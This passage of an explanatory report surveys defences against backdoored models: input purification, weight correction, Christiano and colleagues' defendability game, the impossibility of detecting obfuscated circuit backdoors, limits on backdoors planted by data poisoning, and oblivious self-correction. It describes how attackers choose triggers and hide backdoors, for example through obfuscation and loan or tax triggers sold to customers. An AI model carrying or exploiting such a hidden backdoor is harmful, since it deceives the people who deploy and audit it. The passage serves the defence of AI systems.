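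**Input purification** alters every input to destroy any trigger in it. One team blurred images or filtered out their fine detail, because image triggers are often small, sharp patterns. The nearest equivalent for text is to have another model paraphrase each request. Paraphrasing should break a secret string, but not a trigger that depends on meaning, such as signs that the user works for a federal contractor. It would also damage requests whose exact wording matters, as it often does in code.

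**Model correction** changes the weights. In SEAM, the defender first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it loses both its proper task and the backdoor. The defender then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. SEAM does not require the trigger, and Reese and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences on image and language tasks. Tele-LoRA, a method for large language models, is trained on models with known backdoors. It uses a model's activations on harmless sentences to predict a correction to the weights.

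Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance remains unsolved. Current methods reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing is left. They also question methods that need examples of triggered inputs, since an attacker would not provide any. They suggest combining families of methods, with a lightweight filter to catch suspicious inputs and a slower method to correct the model afterwards.

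### A game about suspicious inputs

Competitions measure how well a defence works against known attacks. Christiano and colleagues asked when a defence can be guaranteed to work against any attack. Because proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable by inspection, they let the defender see a particular input along with the model. The defender has to decide whether that input is the trigger, as a monitor would for a model in use.

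The game concerns a class *F* of models that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original model *f* from the class and a distribution *D* of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x\** but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs from *D*.
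4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender can inspect the model completely and must say which pair it has.

The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker strategy, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

#### Why chance has to pick the trigger

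The original and the backdoored model differ only in which one came first. If the attacker could choose the original after learning the trigger, it could exploit this symmetry by removing an oddity from a model instead of adding one.

Suppose each model in the class approves exactly one loan application out of an enormous number. The attacker learns that the trigger is Smith's application. It chooses an original model that approves only Smith and a backdoored model that approves only one other applicant, picked at random. The two models disagree about Smith, as the rules require, and about just that other applicant.

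In either case, the defender almost always sees a model that approves one apparently random applicant, and an unrelated application that the model rejects. The defender can only guess whether the model is the original or the backdoored one. This trick fails if the attacker has to choose the original before the trigger is chosen at random. The original will almost certainly reject the trigger application, so the backdoored model has to approve it, and the defender can see that this application is the model's one special case.

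A real planter can usually choose its own trigger, so the game gives the defender an advantage that a verifier may not have. The game is most realistic when the planter has to serve any customer, like the dishonest firm that sells loan approvals to all applicants.

### How flexibility hides a backdoor

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

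max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(*F*) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Consider models that answer 1 to every number above some cut-off. Such a model can answer either way on any single number, but none can answer 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

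The defender uses the suspect model's answers to other inputs to predict how the original model would have answered the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions contradict the suspect model's actual answer.

In the first example, the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Their product is 0.001, so the best possible confidence is about 99.9%, ignoring the constant. In the proof, the defender uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, small enough that each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If a sample includes no such input, the prediction made from it is wrong at most 0.5% of the time (1,000 ÷ 200,000). After allowing for errors in the vote, the proof guarantees a confidence of about 98.5%.

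If ε stays the same but the VC dimension rises to a billion, their product is 1,000, the second term in the formula is far below ½, and the best guaranteed confidence is 50%. The class is then so flexible that a model's answers on other inputs need not reveal anything about its answer on this one. An attacker can therefore reverse a single answer, and the defender will have nothing to compare it with.

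Large neural networks are closer to the second case, because a network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. For a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee is useful only if ε is well below one in a billion. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by random testing, but easier to defend against in this game because the attacker has to leave more of the model's answers intact.

The theorem describes the worst model in a class, and ordinary training may produce models that are much more regular than that. A defence could then do better than 50% in practice, but without this guarantee.

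### Defenders with limited time

The voting strategy takes exponential time, so nobody could run it at scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time when ε is sufficiently small. A class is efficiently defendable if it is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast method can build a close copy of any model in the class from random examples. The defender uses this method to make its predictions.

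Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the path the input takes determines the output. For trees of limited size and evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to count the tests on the suspicious input's path. Each test halves the share of inputs that reach the end of the path, so a change that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path.

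For example, suppose ε is one in a trillion, or about 1 in 2⁴⁰. The trigger's paths through the original and backdoored trees must then contain at least 40 questions in total, so at least one path has 20 or more. If the trees have at most 1,000 endings, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of following a path that long in the original. The long path is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree. A defender who rejects every input whose path has 20 or more questions will catch nearly all triggers and refuse fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary inputs.

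Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer instead of comparing that answer with others.

At the other extreme, they proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can represent any computation that a reasonably small digital device could perform. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key, reverses the answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result to hide the special case. No polynomial-time defender can then do meaningfully better than guessing.

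Neural networks can compute anything that circuits of comparable size can, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. A defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it might produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, in which information passes through relatively few steps.

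#### Attackers who can only poison data

The impossibility result assumes that the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, as a dishonest developer can. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot achieve the same protection. The model has to learn its rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail to install it.

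Kaneko's experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support this. The backdoor's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the attacker's secret rule rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender still needs examples of triggered inputs, which a verifier who has found nothing does not have. Examples may become available after an incident if the customer has kept records of the model's inputs. The customer could then learn to block the whole family of triggers instead of only the recorded ones.

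### Clean answers from an untrusted model

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even if detection is cryptographically impossible. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of problems. A user who wants 17 + 25 could be unlucky and ask one of those. Instead, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

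- 17 + 60 = 77
- 25 − 60 = 65 (the last two digits of 100 + 25 − 60)
- 77 + 65 = 42 (the last two digits of 142)

The 60 cancels out, so the final answer is correct if all three steps are. At least one step will go wrong about 39% of the time. If the user repeats the process many times with a new random number each time and takes the most common answer, an error becomes much less likely. The user doesn't need to find out which problems the calculator gets wrong.

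To apply this to a backdoored model, the defender replaces the original input with random ones, which are very unlikely to activate the backdoor, and works out the answer from the model's responses. This is safer than blurring, which adds noise to the original input. An attacker can corrupt the answers to every input near the target without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy, and the model will then give the same wrong answer for all the blurred versions.

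#### Which tasks it covers

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the suspect model works, and the defender needs only black-box access. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples. The main assumption is that the task's inputs and correct answers are related in a suitably structured way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover three kinds of such structure.

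**Nearly linear relationships.** The correct answer is close to a weighted sum of *n* input numbers. To find the answer for an input *x\**, the defender picks two random points on a line through *x\** so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. It queries the model on both points and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at *x\**. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of queries does not depend on *n*, and the defender needs no correctly labelled examples.

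The weakness is that small errors grow as the line is extended. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of input numbers. If *n* is 100, the model must be 2,000 times more accurate than the final answer. A refined method reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the real data is harmless.

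If the relationship is nearly polynomial, with the answer depending on products of up to *d* input numbers, the defender fits a curve to *d* + 1 points on the line. Errors can then grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*, ignoring constants, where *n* is the number of inputs, and some growth of this kind is unavoidable. For 100 inputs and *d* = 2, the factor is about 160,000.

**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of *n* inputs that are each +1 or −1 can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs:

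*h*(*x*) = Σ_*S* *c_S* ∏_{*i*∈*S*} *xᵢ*,

where *S* runs over all subsets of the inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy if every weight *c_S* is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender questions the suspect model to find out which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, trustworthy examples. The result is a whole new model that is statistically almost independent of how the attacker chose the old one. The method requires evenly distributed inputs and a suspect model whose average squared error is at most (τ/6)².

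In the defendability game, the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, while nature sets the task. A tax authority could use a method like theirs to protect itself against a screening model whose developer sells tax evaders small changes to their filings, such as a different way of writing an address. The developer could choose any filing, but the authority would never show that filing to the model.

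#### The distance from language models

No method can disarm a backdoor without finding it for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, a model's answers to other questions don't help with the one that matters. The defender would then do about as well by training its own model from examples, so it would have no reason to use the untrusted one.

Nobody has shown that language has the kind of structure these proofs need. The methods for linear and polynomial relationships assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region of numbers, but requests to a language model follow no simple distribution. The proofs also measure a model's accuracy against correct answers, and many requests have no single correct answer. Most importantly, the defender needs a way to break a question into random ones and combine the replies. This is easy for a sum such as 17 + 25, but there is no known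 way to do it for a question such as whether an official should publish an audit.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence. They propose looking for other structured tasks that are common in practice, and using a model's weights to find better ways to break up questions. For now, an agency could apply the guarantees only to simple prediction tasks. An agency with enough reliable examples of such a task may find it easier to train its own model.
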